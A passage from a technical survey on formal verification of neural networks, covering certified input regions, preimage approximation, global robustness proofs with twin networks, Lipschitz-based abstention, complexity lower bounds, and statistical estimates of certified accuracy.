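|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

At 100% agreement, the patterns are too loose to guarantee a label. Even within an l∞ distance of 0.2 from one image of a 1, the pattern for 1 ruled out only two of the nine wrong labels.

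Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, enlarge the tiles by removing neurons that the proof does not need. They free one neuron at a time and run the verifier again, restoring the neuron if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. For the digit 0, this reduced the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised the share of test images inside it from 72% to 98.8%. The reduced patterns for 1 and 4 contain 98.6% and 97.5%. Each took more than 700 runs of the verifier, but a version that frees neurons in random batches reached about 93% with around 30 runs. (The starting pattern for the digit 1 contained 70% of the test images, not the 84% of the 2022 paper, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.)

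All these percentages are shares of test images, not of volume. Geng and colleagues estimate that removing neurons made the three tiles between a million and a billion times larger. They measure how far one can move from a central training image along each axis before leaving the tile. This gives a rough ratio between the volumes of two tiles, but not the share of the cube that either fills.

In a two-dimensional plot of one type of ACAS Xu encounter, balls around three reference points covered 4% of the area where the right advice is a weak left turn. Coverage rose to 26% with a pattern learned from the whole area, and to 32% with a reduced version of that pattern. So even in two dimensions, a single pattern left about two-thirds of the area uncovered.

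The share of test images inside a pattern doesn't have to fall as the input dimension rises. The practical limit is the verifier, which must handle more neurons in larger networks. For CIFAR-10, the 2022 paper verified patterns only inside balls around single images. At an l∞ radius of 0.12, ten times the usual size for that benchmark, it certified three of seven images, each against one wrong label. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the 2024 paper estimated patterns over 8,192 neurons but could not verify any of them.

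### Working back from the output

Activation patterns start from data, but one can also start from an output, such as "the score for dog is the highest", and look for all the inputs that produce it. This set is the preimage of the output. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, but a union of polytopes can approximate it from inside, and each polytope is a certified tile.

The polytopes come from the same linear bounds that verifiers use. Suppose a verifier finds that w(x) ≥ x₁ + … + x_d − d/4 on the unit cube, where a positive w means that the property holds. Then every point whose coordinates add up to more than d/4 is certified, which covers 7/8 of the square for d = 2 and nearly all of the cube for d = 784. As the last section showed, trimming the remaining box to fit such a bound removes nothing in four or more dimensions. Using the half-space itself as a tile avoids this problem,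 although real networks rarely have such a convenient bound.

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, present PREMAP2, an improved version of an algorithm called PREMAP. It works as follows:

1. Compute a linear bound on the starting box and keep the polytope where the bound guarantees the output.
2. Estimate from random samples what share of the preimage the polytopes contain.
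3. If the share is below the target, choose the part of the box with the largest missing volume and split it in two.
4. Compute new bounds on both halves and repeat.

Like PyRAT and CORA, the algorithm can split on inputs or on neurons. Björklund et al. note that earlier methods by Kotha et al. and Boetius et al. split only on inputs, which scales poorly beyond a few dimensions. Kotha's method also approximates the preimage only from outside. An outer approximation can still certify inputs. If the output is a forbidden label, every input outside the approximation is safe because the network never produces that label there.

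In the main experiments, PREMAP2 had ten minutes to cover 90% of a preimage. On five control problems with few inputs, it was at least ten times faster than PREMAP and missed the target only once. The other tests used 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in which an attacker may repaint a rectangle of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels in any way. On the harder cases, PREMAP2 finished within the time limit three times as often as PREMAP.

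Coverage here is a share of the preimage inside a stated box. In a patch, only 27 to 108 of the photograph's 3,072 colour values can vary, so the box is a thin slice of the domain. Each polytope has an exact proof, but the coverage figure is an estimate. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) points out that such methods have no theoretical bound on how much they cover, so they must keep sampling to estimate it, which can become slow.

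Tiles that cover 90% of the volume can also miss the inputs that matter most. In a patch with 108 values between 0 and 1, the points whose values all lie between 0.0005 and 0.9995 make up 90% of the volume. Tiles could cover only those points and reach the target, yet miss every patch with even one fully black or fully white pixel. Graffiti and stickers may well contain such pixels.

Some recent work uses preimages only to guide training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems. It approximates the set of states where a certificate's conditions fail and trains the network to eliminate those failures. A separate verifier then has to prove that none remain.

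### Ignoring some directions altogether

The methods so far start from a given network. A designer can instead build a classifier that ignores most directions, so that each tile extends as far as the cube allows in the ignored directions. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, do this by projecting each image onto the p directions in which the training images vary most and classifying it from that projection alone.

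Randomized smoothing in the p-dimensional space then classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. This gives a certificate, valid with high probability, on an l2 ball of radius R in that space. A change to the original image cannot affect the label if the change's projection has length at most R. In the full space, the certified region is therefore a cylinder whose cross-section is a p-dimensional ball and which spans the whole cube in the other d − p directions. If real images lie near the chosen subspace, the cylinder extends along the directions that lead away from the data, which small balls barely cover.

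To compare tiles, Pfrommer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cylinder's volume inside the unit cube. These are the medians for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers:

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Directions kept, out of 3,072 | 450 | 150 |
| Accuracy, standard smoothing | 87.8% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy, projected smoothing | 85.8% | 91.4% |
| Certified volume, standard smoothing | 10^−4377 | 10^−4280 |
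| Certified volume, projected smoothing | at least 10^−3175 | at least 10^−1578 |

Each volume is the share of the whole domain that one tile covers. The guaranteed share grows enormously, while accuracy drops by one or two points, but the share is still practically zero. The true share may be much larger, because the bound caps the radius at p/(2d), or about 0.07 for CIFAR-10, even if the certificate's radius is larger.

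Cylinders cover the cube exactly when their cross-sections cover the cube's p-dimensional shadow. That shadow contains a p-dimensional slice through the centre of the unit cube, which has a volume of at least 1 by a theorem of Vaaler that Pfrommer and colleagues use. The volume argument for balls therefore applies in p dimensions. For R = 1, covering the cube takes at least 10^3465 balls, at least 10^321 cylinders with p = 450, or at least 10^72 cylinders with p = 150. The exponent in the lower bound now depends on p, the number of directions the classifier uses, and even p = 150 is far too large for a complete cover.

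### What else lies inside a large tile

A tile that contains most of the test images of a digit may also contain images that should have a different label. As with any local certificate, the proof cannot rule this out. For a small ball, one can at least argue that an image barely different from a 1 is still a 1, but two images that activate the same neurons may look nothing alike.

At 99% agreement, there were 24 cases of a test image inside the wrong digit's pattern, against 7,815 images inside the right one. If such a pattern has a proof, the network mislabels every wrong-digit image inside it. Geng and colleagues argue that some of these cases are faults in the data, and show an image labelled 7 that looks like a 1. These results are reassuring about ordinary digits, but they are little evidence about the rest of the tile. A tile that follows the network's decisions closely is likely to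 include static-like images of the kind Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli found.

In the extreme case, a tile could be the set of all inputs that the network labels 1. The tile would be as large as possible, but its certificate would be a tautology. We can use a proof to check whether the network's answer is right only if the region's description has a meaning independent of that answer. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) similarly criticizes activation patterns for depending on one particular network. It instead derives its requirements from existing algorithms for the same task, so the requirements apply to other networks and engineers can check them against what they know.

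When a network has few inputs, one can translate its tiles into terms that people can judge. Gopinath and colleagues fitted boxes inside their ACAS Xu polytopes, which turns each tile into a rule with a range for every input, and aviation experts confirmed several of these rules. However, the boxes leave out much of the tiles. Of 20 boxes the researchers list, 18 fix at least one of the five inputs at a single value and so have no five-dimensional volume.

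## Whole-domain proofs without tiles, and their own limits

The adversary argument against leaving holes applies to methods that learn about a network one region at a time. A verifier can also use the weights to reason about all inputs at once. In an earlier example, a verifier using linear bounds proved in one step that a function of 784 inputs is positive on the whole cube, while a simpler verifier needed more than 10^566 boxes.

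That example concerns single inputs, whereas global robustness concerns pairs of inputs. One way to prove global robustness without tiles is to put two copies of the network into a single query, one for each input. Another is to compute a single bound on how fast the scores can change across the whole domain, and let the classifier decline to answer when the gap between its top two scores is too small.

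### Two copies in one query

Let x and x̂ be any two inputs in the domain that are at most ε apart in l∞ distance. The query is for the largest amount, η, by which one of the network's scores can differ between two such inputs. The score-based form of global robustness then holds for that score with any limit above η. Neither input is fixed, so this one result covers the whole domain.

A solver for mixed-integer linear programs can find the exact answer. Such a program consists of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the input y of a ReLU neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the following constraints describe its output z = max(0, y):

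z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces z = y, and setting a = 0 forces z = 0. In the worst case the solver must try both values for every neuron, which gives 2^n cases for n neurons. As Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out, a second copy of the network doubles the exponent, so for 50 neurons the number of cases rises from about 10^15 to about 10^30. The exponent now depends on the number of neurons rather than the number of pixels.

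Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, avoid most of these cases by linking the two copies at every neuron. Let Δy be the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two copies, and Δz the difference between its outputs. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart, so Δz always lies between 0 and Δy. If Δy can range from l < 0 to u > 0, it follows that

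l(u − Δy)/(u − l) ≤ Δz ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l).

These constraints are linear and need no whole-number variables.

A small network from the paper shows why the links help. Its two inputs lie between −1 and 1, its hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5x₁), and its output is max(0, h₁ − h₂). Each input may change by up to 0.1. Without links, a layer-by-layer bound uses only the ranges of h₁ and h₂, which are 0 to 1.5 in both copies, so it allows the output to change by up to 1.5. The links add the constraint that h₁ and h₂ each change by at most 0.15, which lowers the bound to 0.3, while the true maximum change is 0.2.

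The full method looks back over two or three layers at a time and encodes some of the neurons exactly. The number of small problems to solve grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Wang and colleagues tested it on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, with ε = 0.001, and on digit classifiers, with ε = 2/255:

| Task | Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact integer program | Linked copies | Largest score change | Proved limit |
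|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel consumption | 16 | 8 hours | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| Fuel consumption | 32 | over 24 hours | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| Fuel consumption | 64 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 50 s | at least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| Digits, one of ten scores | 5,824 | not run | not run | 3.5 hours | at least 0.519 | 1.521 |

The linked copies handle far larger networks than the exact methods, but the limits they prove are loose. For a second score of the digit network, an attack found a change of 0.407, while the proved limit is 1.175. The proof therefore guarantees that one of these two labels stays ahead of the other only if its lead exceeds about 2.7. If the changes found by the attack were the true maxima, a lead of 0.93 would be enough. Inputs with leads between 0.93 and 2.7 may well be robust, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

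A limit on score changes is more directly useful when the output is a measurement. In a case study by Wang and colleagues, a network estimates the distance to the car in front from a camera image with 3,456 colour values. They proved that changing every value by up to 2/255 changes the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's error on the collected images was at most 0.0730, so the combined error for those images is at most 0.1298. A separate analysis showed that the cruise control remains safe as long as the error stays within 0.14.

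If every colour value can vary by more than 4/255, covering the same domain would take at least 2^3456 boxes of radius 2/255, or about 10^1040. The two-copy proof doesn't need such a covering. However, the figure of 0.0730 comes from a data set, so the safety argument as a whole is not a proof about every image.

Splitting the problem into cases can tighten such bounds. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* splits on the sign of a difference Δy instead of on whether a single neuron is on or off. If Δy is positive, Δz lies between 0 and Δy, a narrower range than the linear constraints above allow. In the paper's small example, splitting on a neuron leaves the output change between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on a difference raises the lower bound to −0.067. On 817 problems, ranging from collision avoidance to traffic signs, splitting on differences solved more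 problems in less time than splitting on neurons. It can still fail to prove a true property, because fixing the sign of Δy does not determine Δz.

### Two copies and a threshold

VHAGaR, a tool by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, looks for the smallest lead that protects a label from a given change. Among the inputs whose label the change can flip, it searches for the one with the largest lead, since every input with a larger lead is safe. The solver raises the lower limit on this lead by finding inputs that flip, and reduces the upper limit through proofs. If time runs out, inputs with a lead above the upper limit are still guaranteed to be safe.

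VHAGaR also uses relations between the copies to reduce the number of cases. If the change blackens one pixel, every first-layer neuron that doesn't receive that pixel has the same value in both copies, so the copies can share one on-off variable for that neuron. The value of a neuron that receives the pixel with a positive weight can only fall. An l∞ change gives no such equalities at the input, because it can alter every pixel separately.

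To get a good lower limit early, VHAGaR first attacks thousands of inputs with widely varying leads, searching for inputs with even larger leads that the change can still flip. On networks of 20 to 2,077 neurons with a three-hour timeout, the gap between the lower and upper limits averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. For one digit network, VHAGaR found the exact lead above which adding a black 3-by-3 square in the centre of the image can never change the classification from 2 to 3.

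The guarantee covers every image in the cube, including static. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe this as a safe overestimate of the meaningful inputs. But a meaningless image may determine the required lead, which could then be higher than necessary for real digits.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use softmax confidence as the threshold and Marabou as the solver. Marabou handles only functions made of linear pieces, and softmax is not one of them. The confidence in a label depends on its own score and on the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores. They replace that sum with bounds based on its largest term, and then approximate the remaining S-shaped curve with 35 straight segments. For m labels, the resulting error in the confidence is at most

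(m − 2)/(√(m − 1) + 1)² + 0.01.

The approximation's error bound is 0.01 for two labels, 0.34 for five and 0.51 for ten. The approximation is accurate for yes-or-no decisions but nearly useless for a ten-label digit classifier, where the computed confidence could be off by about half of the range from 0 to 1.

The tests used networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on tables of personal data. For a network that rates credit applicants, the solver found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. Three other networks were robust at every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

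The second result is less impressive than it sounds. With two labels, confidence never falls below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 exempts almost no inputs. No classifier can be robust right up to a decision boundary, so a two-label network that passes this test can hardly change its label as its continuous inputs vary. One of the three networks predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. It is 77% accurate, but about three-quarters of the people in that data set earn less, so always predicting the lower income would be almost as accurate.

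Athavale and colleagues also checked fairness, which requires that changing a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity never changes a confident answer. For a network that predicts reoffending, they found a counterexample at a confidence threshold of 0.99 within 26 seconds. They proved fairness at 0.999 in 171 minutes, but the proof doesn't cover people for whom the network is less than 99.9% confident.

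### One Lipschitz bound and an abstention label

A Lipschitz constant turns a single run of the network into a certificate on a ball, but covering the domain with such balls still takes exponentially many runs. Leino and colleagues avoid the cover by building the check into the classifier. Let y_i be the score of label i at an input x, let j be the label with the highest score, and let K_i be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i. The network gets one extra output for abstention:

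y_⊥ = the largest value, over all labels i other than j, of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε.

The classifier answers j if y_j is above y_⊥, and otherwise abstains. For example, suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3 and every K_i is 2. At ε = 0.4, y_⊥ is 3 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.6, which is below 5, so the classifier answers. At ε = 0.6, y_⊥ rises to 5.4, so the classifier abstains.

**Claim.** If the classifier answers j at x, the original network is ε-robust at x. If the classifier answers at two inputs at most 2ε apart, it gives the same answer at both.

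*Proof.* Take any x′ within ε of x. Score j is at least y_j − K_jε at x′, and any other score i is at most y_i + K_iε. Since y_j is above y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε, score j is still the highest, so the original network labels x′ as j. The second part follows because, by the midpoint argument given earlier, two ε-robust inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart. ∎

The proof works in any norm and on any domain that contains the midpoint of any two of its inputs, and it doesn't require running the classifier on any input. The only fact it needs about the weights is a valid bound K_i for each score. In the l2 norm, Leino and colleagues compute this bound by multiplying the spectral norms of the layers. The product is a valid bound because a layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector, and ReLUs never increase distances. The calculation is fast even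 for large networks.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can greatly overestimate how much the network stretches its inputs, because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1. Each layer has spectral norm 1, so the product is 1, but together they shrink every input by a factor of 10. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the product was on the order of 10^7, and the classifier abstained on every test image it would have labelled correctly.

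The method therefore depends on training. Abstention is never the right answer for a training image, so ordinary training on the extended network penalises it and pushes the bound down. For CIFAR-10, the bound fell to 15.8, and the true constant of that network is at least 11.0. In 2021 these were the best results for certificates that hold with certainty:

| Data | l2 radius ε | Accuracy without abstention | Correct and certified | Test images declined |
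|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2% to 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% to 41.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 13.1% to 77.6% |

The last column follows from the two before it. The classifier declines every image it would label correctly but cannot certify, and it may or may not decline the images it would mislabel.

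Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing. However, the network is less accurate, at 77.0% without abstention compared with 85.7% for one with ordinary training. The certified radius is also small, at 36/255, or 0.141, in l2 distance. Changing all 3,072 colour values by one step out of 255 moves an image by 0.217, which is already beyond that radius. Leino and colleagues note that the corresponding product for the l∞ norm is loose.

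The guarantee places no limit on abstention, so a classifier that always abstains satisfies it. A test set can estimate how often the classifier abstains on natural images. Leino and colleagues would like it to abstain only on inputs away from the data manifold, but those inputs make up most of the cube. To guarantee robustness at an l∞ radius of 0.1, the classifier that separates bright images from dark ones must abstain on all but a tiny fraction of random static, even with a perfect Lipschitz bound.

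Leino and colleagues prove that if local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points, some other function gives those points the same labels and certifies them all with a single constant for the whole domain. The score of the function they construct grows steadily with distance from the boundary between differently labelled Voronoi cells. The theorem does not show that training will find such a function, or that the product of spectral norms will be close to the function's true Lipschitz constant.

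### Counting linear regions

Both shortcuts give up something to avoid the exponential count. An exact method could instead list every linear region of the network and solve an ordinary linear program in each.

Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat surface, where the neuron switches on or off. In two dimensions, three lines create at most seven regions. In general, n flat surfaces in d dimensions create at most

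C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n surfaces. For fixed d, this grows like n^d. Inside each region, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of x, so the second layer divides the region by the same rule. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, use this argument to list all the regions of a network with l layers of width n in a time of about n^((l−1)d), multiplied by a power of the network's size. The exponent has l − 1 because the output layer has no ReLUs.

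An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each layer can divide a region into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so the network has at most about 10^38 regions. Treating the 300 neurons as independent would give a bound of 2^300, or about 10^90. The low input dimension therefore reduces the bound by a factor of more than 10^50, but 10^38 regions are still far too many to list. Current verifiers can still solve the whole ACAS Xu benchmark because they don't need to visit most of these regions.

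With 784 inputs, the formula offers no such saving. Fifty neurons in the first layer can then produce all 2^50 on-off combinations.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer whose running time is polynomial in the number of neurons when d is fixed, but exponential in d. It proves a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which choose among a list of linear functions by taking minimums and then a maximum. The two-input networks in TLLVerifyBench are of this type. Converting a deep network into a lattice network does not make verification fast in general, because the lattice network can be exponentially larger than the original.

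### Why enumeration is hard to beat

The number of regions limits one method. Froese and colleagues ask whether any algorithm can avoid an exponent that grows with d. They study whether a network's output is positive for some input. If the output is a forbidden label's lead over the other labels, this is the same as asking whether the network ever gives that label.

The best one could hope for is an algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in d, meaning that its running time is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size N. For example, 2^d · N² has this form, but N^d doesn't. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, the first is about 10^9 and the second is 10^30.

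The classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before it, describe problems that probably have no such algorithm. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1], which most researchers believe is impossible. A standard example is deciding whether a network of friends contains k people who all know each other, with k as the parameter.

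Froese and colleagues turn a version of this problem into a neural network with k inputs. In this version, everyone belongs to one of k teams, and the group must have one member from each. The construction has three steps:

1. Give each person a whole number, chosen so that all sums of two numbers are different. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property.
2. For each team, add a function of one input that rises to 1 in a narrow spike at each member's number and is 0 elsewhere. The input then selects a member.
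3. For each pair of teams, add a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike of height 1 at the sum for each pair of people who know each other.

With three teams, there are three functions of the first kind and three of the second. Their total reaches 6 exactly when three people, one from each team, all know each other, and is otherwise at most 5. Subtracting 5 gives a network whose output is positive for some input exactly when such a group exists. Each spike can be built from three ReLUs, so one hidden layer is enough, and the network's size is proportional to the number of people and friendships.

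The spikes resemble the adversary's pyramid, but they can be found without a search, by reading the weights. The hard part is deciding whether enough of them overlap at one point. A verifier that could decide this in fixed-parameter tractable time would also solve the friendship problem.

The construction shows that verification is W[1]-hard in d for networks with two layers, counting the output layer. Froese and colleagues also prove that it is W[l−1]-hard for networks with l layers.

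A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, gives a lower bound on the running time. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis is that for any algorithm the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n. This is unproven, but if it is true, any algorithm that verifies networks of a fixed depth needs time of at least N^k, where k grows in proportion to d.

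Listing the regions is therefore optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. The theorem does not rule out a method with an exponent of d/10, which would be a large improvement for networks with few inputs.

The second copy of the network makes the solver's task larger but does not move it to a harder complexity class. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that several properties of pairs of inputs are co-NP-complete, the same class as ordinary properties of single inputs. One of the pair properties is that changing a private part of the input never affects the output.

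Lipschitz constants are no easier to compute. Froese and colleagues prove that finding the exact constant is W[l−1]-hard in d, and that for three or more layers even approximating it within a fixed factor is hard. If the standard assumptions about hard problems hold, any fast method, including the product of spectral norms, must give very loose bounds for some networks.

### Two different barriers

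The covering bound and the hardness result both contain an exponent that grows with d, but they differ in scope. The covering number depends only on the domain and the radius, so a method that uses only balls of radius 0.1 needs 5^784 of them to cover the digit cube, however simple the network is. This bound requires no unproven assumption, but it does not apply to methods that read the weights. For the classifier that uses only the first pixel, for example, it is easy to tell from the weights that the other 783 pixels have no effect.

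The worst-case hardness result means that no algorithm, even one that reads the weights, is fast on all networks. A particular network may still have a short proof, and a designer can choose such a network. Leino and colleagues trained networks with thousands of inputs whose whole-domain guarantee takes seconds to check, because the training keeps the product of spectral norms small.

According to Wurm, Soltanalian showed that if small random noise is added to every weight of a worst-case network, no verifier that always gives the right answer runs in polynomial time on average, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all NP problems. Hard networks are therefore not isolated cases that a slight change of weights would remove. The result does not show that training produces them, so it leaves open whether they occur in practice.

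A low input dimension doesn't guarantee an easy proof either. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network with a single input ever has a positive output is already NP-hard if the number of layers can grow. Five balls of radius 0.1 cover the unit interval, but a deep network can have exponentially many linear pieces inside each ball, so certifying even one ball may be hard.

Designers can also restrict the network so that exact answers are easy to compute. Froese and colleagues show this for input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input. Their exact Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time in the l1 norm, and computing it in the l∞ norm is fixed-parameter tractable in d. However, the restriction is severe. If a two-label classifier decides by whether a convex function is above zero, the inputs where the function is at or below zero form a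 convex set, so the average of two images with that label must also have it, even if it looks like neither of them.

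## What a partial cover does establish

For many networks, it is feasible to certify only a small part of the domain. The certificates establish the label inside their tiles but, by the adversary argument, imply nothing about the label elsewhere. Further conclusions require knowing how often inputs fall inside the tiles, or checking whether each input does as it arrives.

### Certified accuracy as a probability

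Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from the source a classifier will face in use, and the classifier is correct and certified on 9,000 of them. The best estimate of the probability that it will be correct and certified on the next input is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89.4% to 90.6%, and the exact Clopper–Pearson method gives the same figures to this precision. For the CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04%, the interval is 65.1% to 67.0%.

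This calculation does not depend on the input dimension, so ten thousand random draws give the same precision in 3,072 dimensions as in five. A cover would need exponentially more tiles in the higher dimension.

Showing statistically that failures are very rare takes many tests. If the failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − q)^n, or about e^(−qn). This is 5% when qn is about 3. So 10,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

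In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained agents to steer around obstacles and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, which rules out only collision rates above about 3%. In a separate test, the same agents had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%, and a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them.

Some certificates are only probably true. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, each certificate depends on averages over random noise. If each of 10,000 certificates has a 0.1% chance of being false, about ten may be false. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) avoids this by dividing a small total error allowance among all the bounds it needs for the test set.

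### When the estimate stops applying

The interval assumes that the test inputs are independent draws, that later inputs come from the same distribution, and that nobody used the test set to tune the network. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) makes the first two assumptions for a vehicle's classifier but warns that they hold approximately at best. Consecutive video frames, for instance, are nearly identical. If 10,000 frames come from 100 drives, and all the frames of a drive pass or fail together, the effective sample size is 100. The interval around 90% then widens to 82% to 95%.

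A change in the mix of inputs can matter even more. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Expected accuracy is 87% for a user if nine in ten of their questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, and 59% if those proportions are reversed. Certified accuracy depends on the mix in the same way.

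The estimate still holds if an adversary moves a randomly drawn input by at most ε, by the first theorem of Mangal and colleagues. But an adversary who can choose the input freely can search for the 10% of inputs without a certificate and submit only those. The probability p then no longer describes the inputs the classifier receives.

### Volume against probability

Coverage by volume is the share of the domain inside the tiles, and coverage by probability is the chance that an input encountered in use falls inside one. One can be close to 1 while the other is close to 0. For example, nearly all of the 784-pixel cube consists of images that look like static, with an average pixel value close to 0.5, whereas handwritten digits are mostly black background and average about 0.13.

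Suppose a proof shows that a network is robust on every image with an average pixel value below 0.4. The proof covers nearly every digit but less than a millionth of the cube's volume. A proof for averages between 0.4 and 0.6 would cover more than 99.9999% of the volume but almost no digits.

Probability is more useful than volume for predicting performance, but it requires a known and stable source of inputs. Volume doesn't require one, but it gives an image of static as much weight as an image of a digit. In a domain with few input variables, where most combinations of values can occur, the two measures are usually closer, and looking for safe regions by volume makes more sense.

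### Finding safe boxes by sampling

Listing all the safe parts of a region exactly is #P-hard, as noted earlier, and no fast deterministic algorithm can even approximate their total volume within a constant factor unless P = NP. ε-ProVe, the method of *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, therefore replaces proofs with random samples:

1. Add an output to the network that is zero or positive when the property holds and negative when it fails.
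2. Take a box, run the network on n random points in it, and record the lowest and highest values of this output.
3. If the lowest value is at least zero, list the box as safe. If the highest value is negative, list it as unsafe.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half along one input and repeat the procedure on both halves.
5. Stop cutting when the sides have length ε. Boxes that are still undecided do not count as safe.

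If more than 0.5% of a box's volume violates the property, each sample misses the violations with probability below 0.995, and all n samples miss them with probability below 0.995^n. For n = 3,500, the number used in the experiments, this bound is about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance that any box listed as safe violates the property in more than 0.5% of its volume is below 0.1%.

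The experiments covered small test networks, networks that steer a robot, and ACAS Xu. The shares below are volumes of the region to which the property applies, which need not be the whole domain:

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe share found | Reference value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network 1 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Small test network 2 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
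| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| Robot navigation 2 | 22 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |

For the two small networks, the reference value is an exact count, and each count took more than three hours. For the others, it is an estimate from a million random points, which gives the size of the safe area but not its location. An ordinary verifier confirmed both 100% results.

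Allowing 0.5% of violations is less reassuring in high dimensions. In two dimensions, a square with 0.5% of a box's area is 7% as wide as the box, but in 22 dimensions, a smaller box with 0.5% of the volume is 79% as wide in every direction. A box that ε-ProVe lists as safe could therefore contain a wide unsafe region, and a robot might spend much of its time there.

ε-ProVe is also guaranteed to find at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the safe area's volume if that area divides into boxes with sides of at least kε. For k = 10, this is 64% with two inputs, 33% with five and 0.7% with 22. The guarantee also requires the permitted share of violations to be below ε^d. With ε = 0.1 and 99.9% confidence, that takes about 700,000 samples per box for five inputs and about 7 × 10^22 for 22. With 3,500 samples, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for ACAS Xu or the robots, so the evidence for good coverage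 there is the comparison with random sampling.

A verifier can prove which of these boxes are safe. Corsi, Amir and colleagues used Marabou to check each box that ε-ProVe listed as safe, and moved the box to the unsafe list if Marabou found a counterexample. This took about two hours per agent on a cluster with 160 processors.

### Weighting cells by how often they occur

Engineers who assess software reliability call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, combine it with robustness tests to estimate λ, the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input. They divide the domain into cells and compute

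λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w_mλ_m,

where wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell. If one cell receives 95% of inputs with an error rate of 1%, and another receives 5% with an error rate of 20%, then λ is 1.95%.

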